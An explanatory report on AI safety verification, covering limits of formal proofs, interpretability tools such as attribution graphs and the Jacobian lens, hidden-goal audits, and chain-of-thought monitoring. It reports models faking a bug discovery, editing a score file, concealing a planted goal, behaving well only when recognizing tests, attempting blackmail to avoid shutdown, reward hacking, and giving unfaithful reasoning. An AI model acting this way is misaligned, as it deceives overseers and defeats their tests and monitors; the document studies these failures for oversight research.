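One proposal is to specify safety for a system as a whole when its parts are hard to describe. For example, nobody can define exactly what it takes to recognize a pedestrian in a camera image, but engineers can specify that a car must not hit anyone. AI could also look for cases where two proposed specifications give different results, and people could decide which result they want. This seems useful for a task with clear limits, but it is much less clear that anyone could list everything an AI working in many fields must avoid.

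### Modeling the physical world

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that a proof can guarantee facts about symbols but not about the physical world. In his example, engineers formally verified that the software helping to land the Perseverance rover on Mars would run as designed, but they did not prove that the landing would succeed. Dickson says that about half of Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

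Dickson thinks that the most serious threats are too complicated to model. Proving that a piece of DNA is harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Collecting enough data is also a problem. Google took years to map one-millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dickson expects AI to help find proofs, but not to produce the models and measurements soon enough.

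A commenter on his essay objected that this exaggerates what the proposals need. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and that proof requires checking against known sequences, not simulating the body. The commenter is right that this is far easier, but a list of known pathogens would not stop a capable AI from designing a harmful sequence that is not on it.

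Dickson also says the proposals promise a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that the proposals allow a specification to include probabilities. This answers the objection that they demand certainty, but a probability still depends on the world model used to calculate it.

Dalrymple and colleagues defend formal models more generally, arguing that every plan for safe AI relies on beliefs about the world and that a formal model at least makes those beliefs explicit. They also argue that if AI becomes able to carry out complicated plans reliably, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is plausible, but such a model might exist only inside the AI, in a form nobody can read.

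People are especially hard to model. In the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a critic asked how anyone could describe human psychology broadly enough to cover everything an AI might exploit. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a model could include a set of things people might do, without predicting which they will do, and that the verifier could check the AI against all of them. But if the model allows residents near the dam to do anything, a resident could walk into the riverbed just as a gate opens, so no plan that opens a gate would pass. The builders therefore have to exclude some behavior, and someone has to judge whether each exclusion is reasonable.

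Even a sound proof may describe a different machine from the one in use. Dickson notes that someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot tell whether it is the system the proof describes, and he expects that checking this would require continuous physical inspections.

### Where the work stands in late 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body, has run the Safeguarded AI program since mid-2024. Dalrymple was the program's first director. Its original aims were to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper.

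ARIA has since moved £18 million of the program's funding from specialized AI to tools for writing and checking proofs. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose AI was improving so quickly that funding specialized AI no longer seemed worthwhile. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Nora Ammann, who now directs the program, wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. She has made cybersecurity the program's initial focus.

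Formally verifying software is a much narrower aim than proving that AI will not harm anyone, but it has a better record. An American military research program showed that formally verified software, including the operating-system core seL4, could withstand sustained attacks by testers, even on a crewed helicopter. Such proofs have taken enormous human effort, which grows quickly with the size of the software. Ammann hopes that AI will reduce this effort.

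ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* announces £22 million for eight projects that will test whether AI can help prove the correctness of software and hardware in real use, including code on millions of Android devices. These projects have yet to show that AI can do this at scale. The program runs until the end of 2027, and Ammann's May document still describes convincing demonstrations as a goal.

Dalrymple also thinks proofs would help AI companies train models to write code, because a model can learn tricks that pass the tests without solving the problem, whereas a proof has to cover every case. The model could still learn to exploit a weak specification, as in the example of the program that deletes every loan application.

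### What people still have to inspect

When an AI writes a program with a proof that it meets its specification, people no longer need to follow the reasoning that produced the program. They still need to understand the specification and the assumptions about the world and the checker, and to confirm that the proof describes the actual system. Ammann writes that as AI produces more proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

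Automated proof checking could save people a great deal of work when a system changes itself. If an AI proposes 1,000 changes a day, a checker can test every proof against the same specification, and people need to look closely only when someone wants to alter the specification, the world model or the checker. The AI must not be able to alter these on its own. Tegmark and Omohundro propose formal rules for altering them, such as a required vote. Löb's theorem creates a further problem of self-trust when the system must approve a successor that will itself act on proofs.

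Moving inspection to the specification helps only if people can understand it. A specification with 100,000 requirements could be as hard to judge as the bank's 100,000 lending rules, even if every line is readable. The people affected by the specification may also disagree about what it should require. Dalrymple and colleagues say the public should ideally decide together how much risk to accept, which is possible only if people outside the company can see the specification.

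Verification of trained networks depends more directly on inspection. Gross and colleagues shortened their proofs by finding out how their networks worked. Others can check such a proof without repeating that study, but a person or another AI has to understand the network first to find the proof.

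## Reading the reasoning inside a neural network

Gross and colleagues analyzed networks that had one layer and did one task. Interpretability researchers, who study what the internal parts of a trained network represent and compute, are attempting something similar with the language models that people use every day. They can now follow some of the steps by which such a model reaches an answer, though they do not know how much they are missing. They have also found cases where a model's own account of those steps is false.

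### From neurons to features

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces new tokens one at a time. For each token, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, which a series of layers revises. Some layers bring in information from earlier tokens, which is called attention. Others pass the list through neurons, small units that each put out a number. The model's weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, but the activations change, so an inspector has to look at the activations to learn what the model did with a particular sentence.

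She might start by finding out which texts make each neuron active. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2025), writes that a similar approach worked for some neurons in early image-recognition networks. One neuron detected wheels, and another detected cars partly by checking for wheels below. But most neurons in language models responded to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. Researchers think this happens because models represent more concepts than they have neurons, an arrangement called superposition.

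Suppose two neurons have to record which of three subjects a sentence is about.

| Subject | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 1 | 0 |
| Medicine | 0 | 1 |
| Sport | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Neuron 1 is active for both law and sport, so an inspector who reads it alone cannot tell the two subjects apart. Reading both neurons can still be ambiguous, because if both are at 0.7, the sentence could be about sport, or partly about law and partly about medicine. But most sentences are about one subject, so this ambiguity is rare, and the model can record three subjects with two neurons.

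To undo this mixing, researchers train a second network to describe the activations as a sum of features, each of which should stand for one concept. They call it a sparse dictionary because it holds a great many features but uses only a few at a time. In a common version, training looks for the description with the lowest value of

error in reproducing the activations + λ × total strength of the features used.

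The second term works like the penalty CORELS puts on extra rules. When both neurons are at 0.7, "sport at strength 1" and "law at 0.7 plus medicine at 0.7" both reproduce the activations exactly. If λ is 0.1, the first description has a penalty of 0.1 and the second 0.14, so the dictionary gives the first. That would be wrong for a sentence from a malpractice trial, which is about law and medicine.

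Researchers don't choose in advance which concepts the dictionary will contain. After training, people or other AI systems label each feature by reading the texts that activate it. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for hedging or hesitating and one for musical genres that express discontent. Researchers can check a label by changing the feature's strength and observing how the model's output changes. When Anthropic turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations.

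### Tracing which features cause an answer

A list of active features shows which ideas are present but not how the model used them. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic had released in October 2024. They trained a dictionary of 30 million features that could stand in for the neurons, and followed these steps for each prompt:

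1. They ran the prompt through the original model and through a copy in which features replaced the neurons.
2. Wherever the copy's numbers differed from the original's, they added the difference back as an "error node". Nobody can interpret an error node, but its size shows how much the features left out.
3. They fixed the copy's attention to match the original's.
4. They calculated how much each active feature raised or lowered later features and the final answer.
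5. They removed the weak connections and grouped similar features by hand.

The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of which features led to which. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the method in a companion paper.

Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The graph also has a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a remembered association alongside the two-step reasoning.

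The graph describes the copy, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the group suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". If it had only memorized that Dallas goes with Austin, swapping the state features should not have had this effect.

### How the model adds 36 and 59

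When the same model adds 36 and 59, two sets of features work in parallel. One set estimates the sum. Its features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other set uses only the last digits. Its feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

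The estimate can be rough. If the model takes the nearest number with the right last digit, any estimate between 90 and 100 will give 95, but an estimate of 89 would give 85. An inspector who knows this can predict what sort of mistake the model might make on a sum nobody has tried, which she could not do from a list of correct answers.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens, as taught in school. The graph for this conversation showed the same two parallel sets of features. The group's explanation is that the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Training adjusted its weights until it produced correct sums, while its explanations imitate ones in the text it learned from.

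The false explanation does no harm here, since both methods give 95, but comparing it with the answer would not have shown that it was false. A model's explanation of why it refused a loan could be just as unfaithful.

The feature for last digits of 6 and 9 also appears in text that doesn't ask for a sum. In one text that cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicts the publication year, 1995, by in effect adding 36 to 1959. When the group replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the label correctly describes what the feature does, at least in these two settings.

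### How often the tracing works

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, and even in those they think they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Some of their interventions did not work as expected. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer for Michael Batkin because the name is unfamiliar. The graphs suggested that features for unfamiliar names lead the model to decline and that features for familiar names prevent this. However, activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan. Many interventions also had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity to have an interesting effect. The group took this to mean that they had captured only part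 of the mechanism.

The method also cannot show why the model attended to one part of the prompt and not another, because it takes the original model's attention as given. In one case, the group could see that the model had worked backwards from an answer the user suggested, but not why it had used the suggestion.

### Looking for a planted goal

Checking a model for a hidden goal is harder than checking a sum, because the inspector may not know what to look for. Marks and colleagues studied this problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by giving a model a hidden goal. Lindsey and colleagues summarize the procedure.

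The goal concerned reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues trained their model on documents about a fictional study, which described odd preferences that reward models supposedly have, such as for chocolate in every recipe and for poems that end with a verse about the poem. They then trained the model to act on some of these preferences and penalized it for mentioning them. The model began to act on the others too, although nobody had trained it to. After listing the top law schools, for example, it would remind the user to call 911 if they witnessed a crime. It had apparently acquired a general goal of getting high scores from reward models, and it concealed this goal when asked.

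Several teams then had to find out what was wrong with the model. The exercise compared black-box access, which lets auditors only question a model and read its replies, with white-box access, which also lets them examine its internals. According to Amodei, more than one team succeeded. This is encouraging because nobody had told the teams what the goal was. He says only some of the successful teams made good use of interpretability tools, so the result is weaker evidence for interpretability itself. The auditors also knew there was something to find, whereas someone inspecting an ordinary model would not.

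Lindsey and colleagues, who already knew the model's goal, later examined the same model. They found a feature for the reward models' supposed preferences that was active in all 100 short conversations they tested. The feature was active for only one of the same questions when they were given without the conversation format. Suppressing this and related features lowered the probability that the model would add a verse about the poem itself from roughly 48% to 12%.

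When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "chocolate", mostly through connections that did not depend on the features for reward models' preferences. Marks and colleagues had trained it directly to add chocolate, and it seems to have formed a habit that no longer relied much on the goal of satisfying those preferences. Suppressing the features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so the goal had some influence. An inspector who searched only for the goal would have missed most of what caused the answer.

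### The words a model is ready to use

Training a large dictionary takes a lot of compute, and somebody has to interpret every feature. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues presented a tool that requires less work, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens takes the activations at one layer and lists the words they make the model more likely to use, now or later in the text.

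The calculation starts from how a small change in the activations at that layer affects the activations at the final layer, from which the model chooses its next token. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this effect over 1,000 texts to get a table of numbers, *J*. Leaving out a step that rescales the numbers, the lens is

word scores = *W* × *J* × *h*,

where *h* is the list of activations on a new prompt and *W* is the model's own table for turning final activations into a score for each token. Suppose that raising one activation by 0.1 raises the score for "orange" by 0.3 in a third of the texts and has no effect in the rest. Its average effect is 1 point per unit, so if that activation is at 2 on a new prompt, it adds 2 points to "orange". The averaging picks out words that the model is generally ready to use, even if it does not use them this time.

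In one test, the group asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. As the model wrote the word "crookedly", the lens listed "arithmetic" at earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". The model's output contained only the sentence.

The part of the activations that such words describe is small, typically holding about 25 words at once and never accounting for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. But it has a large effect on what the model can report. The group asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then swapped in the representation of a different one. The new item appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials when the group swapped only the part that the lens can read, and in 5% when it swapped only the rest, scaled to the same size.

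Suppressing this part harmed some kinds of reasoning much more than others. The model could still tell whether a text was positive or negative, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell, reaching almost zero under the heaviest suppression.

Gurnee and colleagues then applied the lens to cases from Anthropic's audits of its own models. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens listed "panic" as the model changed course and "fake" as it wrote the word "add", before its text mentioned any deception. In another case, the model edited a file of scores instead of improving the system being scored, and the lens listed "manipulation".

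Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which reports its tests of the model, describes a case in which an auditor gave the model invented search results about Anthropic. The model ignored them and told the user about other news, which was also invented. While it was reading the results, the lens listed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". This showed that the model had recognized the results as fake, though it didn't tell the user.

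### When the model recognizes a test

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehavior on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and it behaved well when it recognized one. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern in the model's activations that represented this recognition and subtracted it. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time.

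Gurnee and colleagues got a similar result in a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 normally said in 71% of runs that the scenario was a test, and it attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers suppressed words such as "fake" and "fictional" inside the model, it called the scenario a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, or about 7%.

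These figures describe models that researchers had altered, so they do not predict how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. In the great majority of the altered runs, it still refused, often on the grounds that blackmail was wrong whatever its situation. But the figures show that a perfect score can partly measure how well a system recognizes tests. Interpretability let the auditors establish this, which they could not have done from the score alone or by running more tests of the same kind.

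### How much of the reasoning people can read

Nobody has measured what share of a model's reasoning people can read. The available figures measure other things.

| What the researchers measured | Share they could read | Why it is not a share of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts to Claude 3.5 Haiku (Lindsey and colleagues) | About 25% | Even these prompts revealed only a small part of the mechanism |
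| Concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet (Amodei) | About 3% or less | The total, a billion or more, is a guess |
| Variation in the activations of recent Claude models (Gurnee and colleagues) | At most 10% | Some activity matters far more than other activity |

The last figure could mislead in either direction. Much of the remaining 90% seems to handle grammar and similar routine work, which an inspector may not need to read. But it also includes calculations that affect what the model does but never become words.

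Yudkowsky's conditions for a cheap flight recorder are a better standard. They require the wish to hide something to be visible, recognizable and recorded in time. A log of the words the Jacobian lens lists would meet the timing condition fairly well, since in the blackmail scenario "leverage" and "threatening" appeared before the model had written anything.

Such a log would do less well on recognition. Most of the listed words make sense to a person, but some lists do not. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model connects them, and a list containing "fake" could mean that the model is planning a deception or has noticed one.

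The lens's main weakness is that it can miss some of a model's reasoning. In its basic form, it can name only concepts that have their own token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words and some ideas may not appear at all. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a misaligned behavior might become so practiced that it bypasses the part of the activations that the lens reads. They do not claim that monitoring with the lens would catch every sophisticated plan.

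The original demand was that a competent outsider be able to inspect the system, but most of this evidence comes from Anthropic studying its own models, whose activations outsiders generally cannot see. Outsiders can use the lens on models with public weights, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on one. To inspect the most capable closed models, an outsider would need the company's permission as well as a good tool.

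### How anyone would notice a gap

Error nodes show how far a set of features falls short of reproducing the model's activations, but not whether the missing part is grammar or a plan. Interventions can also expose gaps. If suppressing the features named in an explanation leaves the behavior partly in place, the explanation is probably incomplete. For example, the model with the planted goal still had about a 12% chance of adding a verse about the poem.

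A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. In about half of the rhyming poems they examined, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for the word that would end the second line, such as "rabbit", before writing that line. In the rest, they could not tell whether the model had not planned ahead or their dictionary lacked the right features.

Researchers can plant faults and count how many an inspection finds, as the auditing exercise did on a very small scale. If inspectors find 29 of 30 planted faults, they have some reason to expect a similar rate for natural faults of the same kinds. But people plant only the kinds of fault they can think of, so the rate may not hold for other kinds.

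Two independent inspections of a model would allow a rough estimate of how many faults both missed, using the method ecologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose one team finds 20 faults and another finds 15, including 10 that the first team also found. The second team found half of the first team's faults. If it found half of all the faults, there are 30 in total. The teams have found 25 between them, so about 5 remain. This estimate would be too low if the faults that are hard for one team to find are also hard for the other. Two teams using the same dictionary, for example, would both miss whatever it leaves out, and far more than 5 faults could remain.

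### What interpretability can promise

Amodei wanted something like an MRI scan for AI, a checkup that would very probably reveal a wide range of problems, such as tendencies to deceive or seek power. He described a race between interpretability and the growing intelligence of models, and said Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He said he would bet strongly that such a scan would exist within five to ten years of his writing, but thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He therefore wanted more people to work on interpretability, and he wanted export controls on chips, which might give that work more time.

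He also expected commercial benefits. He noted that the law requires mortgage lenders to explain their decisions, which keeps them from using models that nobody can see inside. The addition example suggests that a model's own explanation would not be enough to satisfy the purpose of such a law.

Google DeepMind's team had aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, but reported that even a nearly complete account still felt far out of reach. It now picks specific safety problems and measures progress with tasks that have a clear result.

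The team's experience with sparse dictionaries was a major reason for this change. It spent much of 2024 making them reproduce activations more accurately, but later decided that this measure had taught it little. An error of 5% is better than one of 10%, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for a dictionary to be useful for a given task. Results on practical tasks were often disappointing. The team had predicted that detectors built from a few features would work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited the work on Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests, where the simple method of adding or subtracting a pattern worked better than complicated ones.

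Readers of the post disagreed about whether this was progress. One argued that the most important scientific discoveries come from curiosity, and that researchers who consider only plans likely to produce results within ten years will not find them. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. A third had been skeptical of the ambitious program for years and thought its outcome was foreseeable.

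The two companies agree more about the current state of the field than their plans suggest. Researchers from both, including Nanda and two of the people who studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, helped write *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a long survey of what remains unsolved. Amodei's goal for 2027 also falls well short of complete understanding. The companies disagree mainly about whether pursuing complete understanding is a good way to get tools that work.

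For ordinary products, the modest approach seems to have the better record so far. Researchers used it to find a serious flaw in the tests of a leading model without understanding most of that model. But if the argument about self-modification is right, systems that change themselves need stronger inspection. In the earlier calculation, an inspection that caught 90% of faults was almost useless over a million changes. A tool that reliably detected "most" problems could meet Anthropic's goal and still be far too weak for a system that changes itself that often.

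### Whether findings carry over to a successor

The methods carry over to new models better than the findings do. Gurnee and colleagues calculated the lens once for each model, and confirmed their main results on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 as well as Sonnet 4.5. But a feature's label applies only to the network in which researchers found it, so inspectors have to look again if a successor has new weights. Lindsey and colleagues trained a new dictionary of 10 million features to study the model with the planted goal.

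But they can compare two versions of a model in words, which is much easier than comparing long lists of weights. Gurnee and colleagues did this with a model that MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained to cheat on programming tasks. They gave four versions of the model the same 40 ordinary programming requests and counted how often words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared in the lens's lists at the start of each answer.

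| Version | Words about deception |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training only | Essentially none |
| After reading documents about ways to cheat | Already common |
| After practicing on programming tasks | More common |
| After safety training | Less common, but still present |

The lens gave an early warning in the second version, which had not yet practiced cheating. The last version behaved well in chat-like conversations but still misbehaved on longer programming tasks, and the lens showed that the problem remained. This is close to what a reviewer of self-modification needs. But none of the versions showed any such words on requests unrelated to programming, so a reviewer who used only those requests would have approved all four.

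Training can also change what a model's activations represent when it reads the same sentence. In one example, a user mentions taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and says that the pain is gone. At that point in the text, the lens listed "unsafe" and "dangerous" in the finished model. Before Anthropic trained the model to act as an assistant, the lens listed only words like "pain" and "now". A reviewer used to the earlier version would have had to relearn what to expect.

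Developers can also shape this part of a model. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted a task to ask for them. On uninterrupted tasks, words such as "honestly" then appeared in the lens more often, and the model's average dishonesty score on one test fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 is the worst. Suppressing those words raised the score to 0.22, so they contributed to the improvement on this test. A successor trained mainly to produce reassuring words in the lens might not show the same link between words and behavior, and reviewers would have to repeat the suppression test to find out.

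A successor may not reason where today's tools can read it. On a set of mathematics problems, suppressing the part of the activations that the lens reads harmed the model's performance much less when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues think the model was writing down what it would otherwise have had to hold in its activations. A person can read those steps without a lens, but they show how the model reasoned only if the model actually used them.

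## Written reasoning as a record of thought

Most language models solve hard problems better when they can write out their steps, and people can read those steps without special tools. Nobody designed the models to be readable this way. They write out steps because a single pass through the network is too short for a long problem, and they use ordinary language because they learned from text people wrote.

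### Why the steps are there to read

To choose a token, a language model passes lists of numbers up through its layers. Each layer can use results from the layers below it, but a result from a higher layer can reach lower layers only if the model writes it as a token, which becomes part of the input for the next pass.

Suppose a model has 100 layers and each layer can do one step of a calculation. If somebody asks it to apply a rule to a number 1,000 times, it can do at most 100 steps before it has to write down a result and continue from there, so it needs at least nine intermediate results before the answer. Some problems have a shortcut. If the rule is "add 3", the model can add 3,000 all at once. Without a shortcut, it has to use its own text as working memory, much as people use paper for long division.

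Models mostly write their reasoning in English because they first learned to predict an enormous amount of human writing, including worked solutions to problems. Around 2021 and 2022, researchers found that models gave better answers when prompted to think out loud. AI companies later trained "reasoning models" to write much longer chains of thought before answering. This training mainly rewards correct answers, so a model can write whatever text helps it reach them, which could in principle be a private code. So far, it has mostly been language people can follow.

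In November 2021, MIRI (2021) announced the Visible Thoughts Project, a deliberate attempt to get readable thoughts. MIRI offered up to $1.2 million for a collection of text adventure games annotated with their writers' thoughts. In these games, a player types an action and a "dungeon master" describes what happens next. Writers were to play the dungeon master and record their thoughts as they composed each passage, such as which characters knew about the zombies attacking their school.

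A model trained on this collection would write thoughts and then use them to write the story. People could check whether the thoughts affected the story by changing one and seeing if the story changed. MIRI guessed that it would need about 100 games of 1,000 steps each, or some 30 million words, which would take 20 years of writers' time. Nate Soares, who wrote the announcement, had little hope for safety plans that depend on an AI having readable thoughts, but he wanted evidence about whether such thoughts were possible. MIRI shut the project down in May 2024. Since then, training reasoning models on correct answers has produced long, readable chains of thought without such a collection.

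### When a model needs to write, and when it merely tends to

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argues that while this accident lasts, people should use it to oversee AI. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote the paper, as did researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The paper proposes that an automated monitor, usually another language model, read a system's chain of thought and flag anything suspicious, so that people can block an action or look at it more closely.

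They give two reasons to expect that such a monitor would find something to flag. A model cannot do some tasks without writing out steps, and it often writes out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to.

Models don't need to write out their reasoning on easy tasks. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it did the work in its activations and then described a method it had not used. But a model that gets the right answer to the 1,000-step calculation without a shortcut must have written down intermediate results. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most serious harms also require long reasoning. For example, a model trying to copy its own weights out of a company unnoticed would need a complicated plan, part of which it would have to write out.

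However, the model has to write down only what it needs for the next step. A woman planning a bank robbery may need to note when the guards change shifts, but not why she wants to know. Korbak and colleagues accept that a chain of thought could contain only harmless-looking reasoning even on a hard task. They also point out that some dangerous actions take hardly any reasoning. An AI that already has access to a hospital's records could delete them with one command.

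So far, models have revealed their motives because they tend to write out their reasoning. Models working on fairly complicated tasks have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in how their work was scored, and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to" after reading instructions that an attacker had planted. They probably could have done the same things without writing these sentences.

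A tendency can also disappear without any loss of ability. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI asked Astra and two earlier models an easy question (which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse") and told them to think about anything else. The earlier models wrote about the question anyway. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the correct answer.

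If a monitor finds a plan to cheat in a model's written reasoning, that is important evidence on any task. Finding no such plan is good evidence against cheating only on tasks where the model could not have planned to cheat without writing.

### Whether the steps report what produced the answer

Researchers first studied whether chains of thought are faithful. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) inserted mistakes into models' reasoning or reworded it, then checked whether the final answers changed. If an answer stayed the same after they inserted a mistake, it probably did not depend much on that step. The models relied heavily on the written reasoning for some tasks and largely ignored it for others. Larger, more capable models were less faithful on most tasks, perhaps because they needed the text less.

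*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) compared reasoning models' answers to multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The researchers also trained models in settings where exploiting a flaw in the scoring earned rewards. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most settings their chains of thought mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases.

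These rates depend a great deal on the hint, so no single percentage can describe how faithful a model is. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) used different hints and found that DeepSeek-R1 described their influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

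It is also hard to know when a hint has influenced an answer, since the model might have chosen the same answer anyway. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a score that allows for this. Suppose a model answers correctly in 40 of 100 runs without a hint and 80 of 100 with one. The hint must account for at least 40 of those 80 correct answers, or half. If a monitor says that the hint mattered in 30 of the 80, or 37.5%, the score is

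0.375 / 0.5 = 0.75.

The monitor loses nothing for failing to blame the hint for answers the model would have got right without it.

Unfaithful reasoning also appears on ordinary questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests for it without planting hints. For example, if a model answers that one river is longer than another, and also that the second is longer than the first, at least one of its explanations justifies an answer that was reached some other way. Reasoning models do better than others on these tests but still make such errors.

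All this counts against relying on a model's tendency to write out its reasoning. It counts less against the argument from necessity, because a model can use a hint in a single pass, without writing anything. It couldn't do the same with a task that takes more steps than it can complete in a single pass.

### How well a monitor can do

A monitor needs enough information to tell whether the model is, say, cheating, but not a complete account of how the model reached its answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* divides monitorability into whether people can follow the text and whether it contains all the reasoning they would need to reach the same answer.

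In December 2025, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Monitorability*, which measures how often a monitor gets such things right. OpenAI describes the tests as 13 evaluations across 24 environments. They are of three kinds:

- **Intervention.** The testers change something in the task, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor judges whether the change influenced the model.
- **Process.** The model solves a problem with only a few possible solutions, such as a theorem that requires a particular lemma, and the monitor identifies the steps it took.
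- **Outcome.** The testers measure some property of the result, such as whether a program cheats on its tests, and the monitor tries to predict it from the reasoning.

The main score multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything catches every real case but clears no innocent ones, so it scores 0.

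Monitors that could read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and answers, and they generally did better when the chain was longer. A small model that reasons at length can be as capable as a large model that reasons briefly, and Guan and colleagues found that the small one was easier to monitor. It used more computing power overall, so a developer who chose it would be trading computing power for readability, as with sparse networks.

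"Monitoring Monitorability", published in December 2025, reported that most leading models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable, and that further reinforcement learning did not seem to make them materially less so. This was reassuring, but it described the models of the time and may not hold for later ones.

### What could end readability

Training that rewards how a chain of thought looks can teach a model to write reassuring text that no longer reflects how it reaches its answers.

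Developers could also build models that reason in numbers instead of words. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits of information, while the activations behind it consist of thousands of numbers. Some experimental designs feed a model's activations back into it without first turning them into a word. The model's working memory then holds more information, but people can't read it.

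*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) describes a version called a looped transformer, in which the numbers go through the same block of layers several times before the model writes anything. Suppose the 100-layer model from the earlier example runs 40 of its layers five times. Each pass now allows 60 + 5 × 40 = 260 steps, so the model can finish the 1,000-step calculation with three written results instead of nine. It still has to write something, but it does much more of its reasoning between written results.

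Companies have strong reasons to use this design. According to Kahn, studies have found that looped transformers can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Hiding some of the reasoning also makes it harder for competitors to train their own models on that reasoning.

In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used looping in part of Astra. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if this was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the looping so that the model's reasoning stayed legible, and Pachocki promised more detail later. Several of the experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI, pointed out that other companies might go further even if OpenAI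 did not, and asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

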